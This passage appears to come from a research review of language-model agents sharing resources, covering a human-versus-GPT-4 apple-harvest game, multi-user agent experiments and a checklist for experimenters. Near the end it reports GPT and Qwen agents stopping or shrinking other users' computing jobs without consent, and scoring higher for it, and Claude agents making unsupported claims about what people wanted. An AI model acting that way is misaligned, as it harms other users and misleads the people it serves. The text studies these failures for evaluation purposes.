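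The order of a list can affect agents' success as much as its contents. In a version where both agents had to choose the same target, agents told only to take the most useful action succeeded in 96.7 percent of episodes when they saw the targets in the same order, and in none when one of them saw the list reversed. Comparisons of information settings should therefore keep the order in which agents read the same facts the same throughout.

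### People and models picking apples

People and language-model agents have played the same game, with and without a means of talking. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Commons Harvest with six apple trees that died if stripped bare. Every game included a bot that harvested greedily, and the researchers removed apples at random up to three times per game.

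People could exchange short voice messages. The agents ran on GPT-4, read a text description of the part of the map they could see, and could send up to 50 words at each step. They also carried lessons from one game to the next.

People left more apples and trees than the agents did, whether or not they could communicate. Communication made little difference to people but helped the agents leave considerably more, although still fewer than people did. People and agents seemed to get apples about equally often. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people spared the last apples on a tree, while the agents tended to take them.

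The researchers combined four measures into one resilience score: apples left, trees left, equality and how regularly each player got an apple. Half of the score therefore measures what is left, which could favour a group that picks too little. The groups picked at similar rates, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The order of the games may explain some of the gap between people and agents. Every group played nine versions from the easiest to the hardest, so people could improve as the game got harder. The agents could also learn from the lessons they saved, but without communication they did much worse in the later games. Playing the versions in random order would separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty. The gap is also a poor guide to what newer agents would do, because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models and its agents had to picture the map from a description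 while people saw it on a screen.

### When each agent works for a different person

Agents that share a resource may belong to different users. Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements: one agent serving all users, separate agents that could message one another, and separate agents that could not. Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four environments, but the value of messages varied.

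Messages helped teams of Claude Opus 5 agents with the shared computing budget. The teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible value with messages and only 7 percent without them. In a simulated clinic, where agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar, the same model did worse with messages. Teams succeeded with about 70 percent of patients when they could message one another, compared with 81 percent when they couldn't. The clinic's agents all had access to the patients' notes and the calendar, so they could learn what others had done without messages.

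Agents also sometimes failed to act on facts they had. In the harder clinic scenarios, a patient's details arrived over several calls. For 80 percent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant details by the end. When the researchers told agents to act on such details and not to send urgent patients elsewhere, success across all the scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent that a single agent achieved without those instructions.

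In the group-order task, agents acting for 4, 8 or 16 people filled a shared food cart or booked a trip, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of episodes, depending on the model. The agent followed the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in view, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it was not.

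The researchers took failed episodes and ran them again with different fixes:

| Fix | Opus 5: requests honoured | Sonnet 5: requests honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None, a plain rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and owners' confirmation | 78.9% | 72.0% |

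The plain rerun is needed as a control because an episode that failed by chance will often succeed on a second try. After subtracting the plain rerun's success rate, the rule about reading messages turned a further 28 percent of failures into successes for Opus 5 and 32 percent for Sonnet 5. The researchers applied the rule only to failed episodes, so the test doesn't show whether the delay would have spoiled orders that had succeeded.

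Like a common calendar, a common list of priorities can help because each agent can act on it without negotiating. In another task, four agents competed to get software changes checked before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved over 90 percent. Teams reached 97 percent when every agent had the release manager's priority list and a leader announced which change to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well with only the list.

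A group of agents can score well while doing things that users would object to. With the shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it. In the group orders, agents on Claude teams made unsupported claims about what people wanted in more than half of their episodes. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of their environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench. Running each of its 74 scenarios once with a messaging team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

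### A checklist for a designer

Experiments should change one row at a time and keep the model, its settings, the goal, the size and regrowth of the resource, and the number of agents the same.

| What to vary | What else to hold fixed | Side effects to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What agents see of the resource | what they know about regrowth and the end date | catch left untaken, as well as collapse |
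| What they see of one another | their means of attacking or punishing | attacks, and how individual agents fare |
| Who can message whom | stated relationships and the number of messages | agreement on a wrong limit, and agents that never act |
| Whether they announce their plans | what they see of the others | mismatches between private plans, announcements and actions |
| Whether they must read messages before acting | the time available | delays, and successes that the rule spoils |
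| Labels, calendars and priority lists | the order in which agents read other facts | who gets the worst turn or the lowest priority |
| How the prompt tells them to reason | every fact in the prompt | restraint that goes further than the resource requires |

The comparisons also need some fixed controls:

- Have one agent act for everyone, to check that the model can do the task.
- Run a group that has no messages but can read any shared record.
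- Rerun failures without a fix before crediting the fix with a rescue.
- Repeat the test with one greedy replacement under each setting, since information can improve a group's arithmetic without removing the temptation.
- Repeat every condition enough times that one surviving run can't decide the result. With five runs, moving from one survivor to two changes the survival rate by 20 percentage points.
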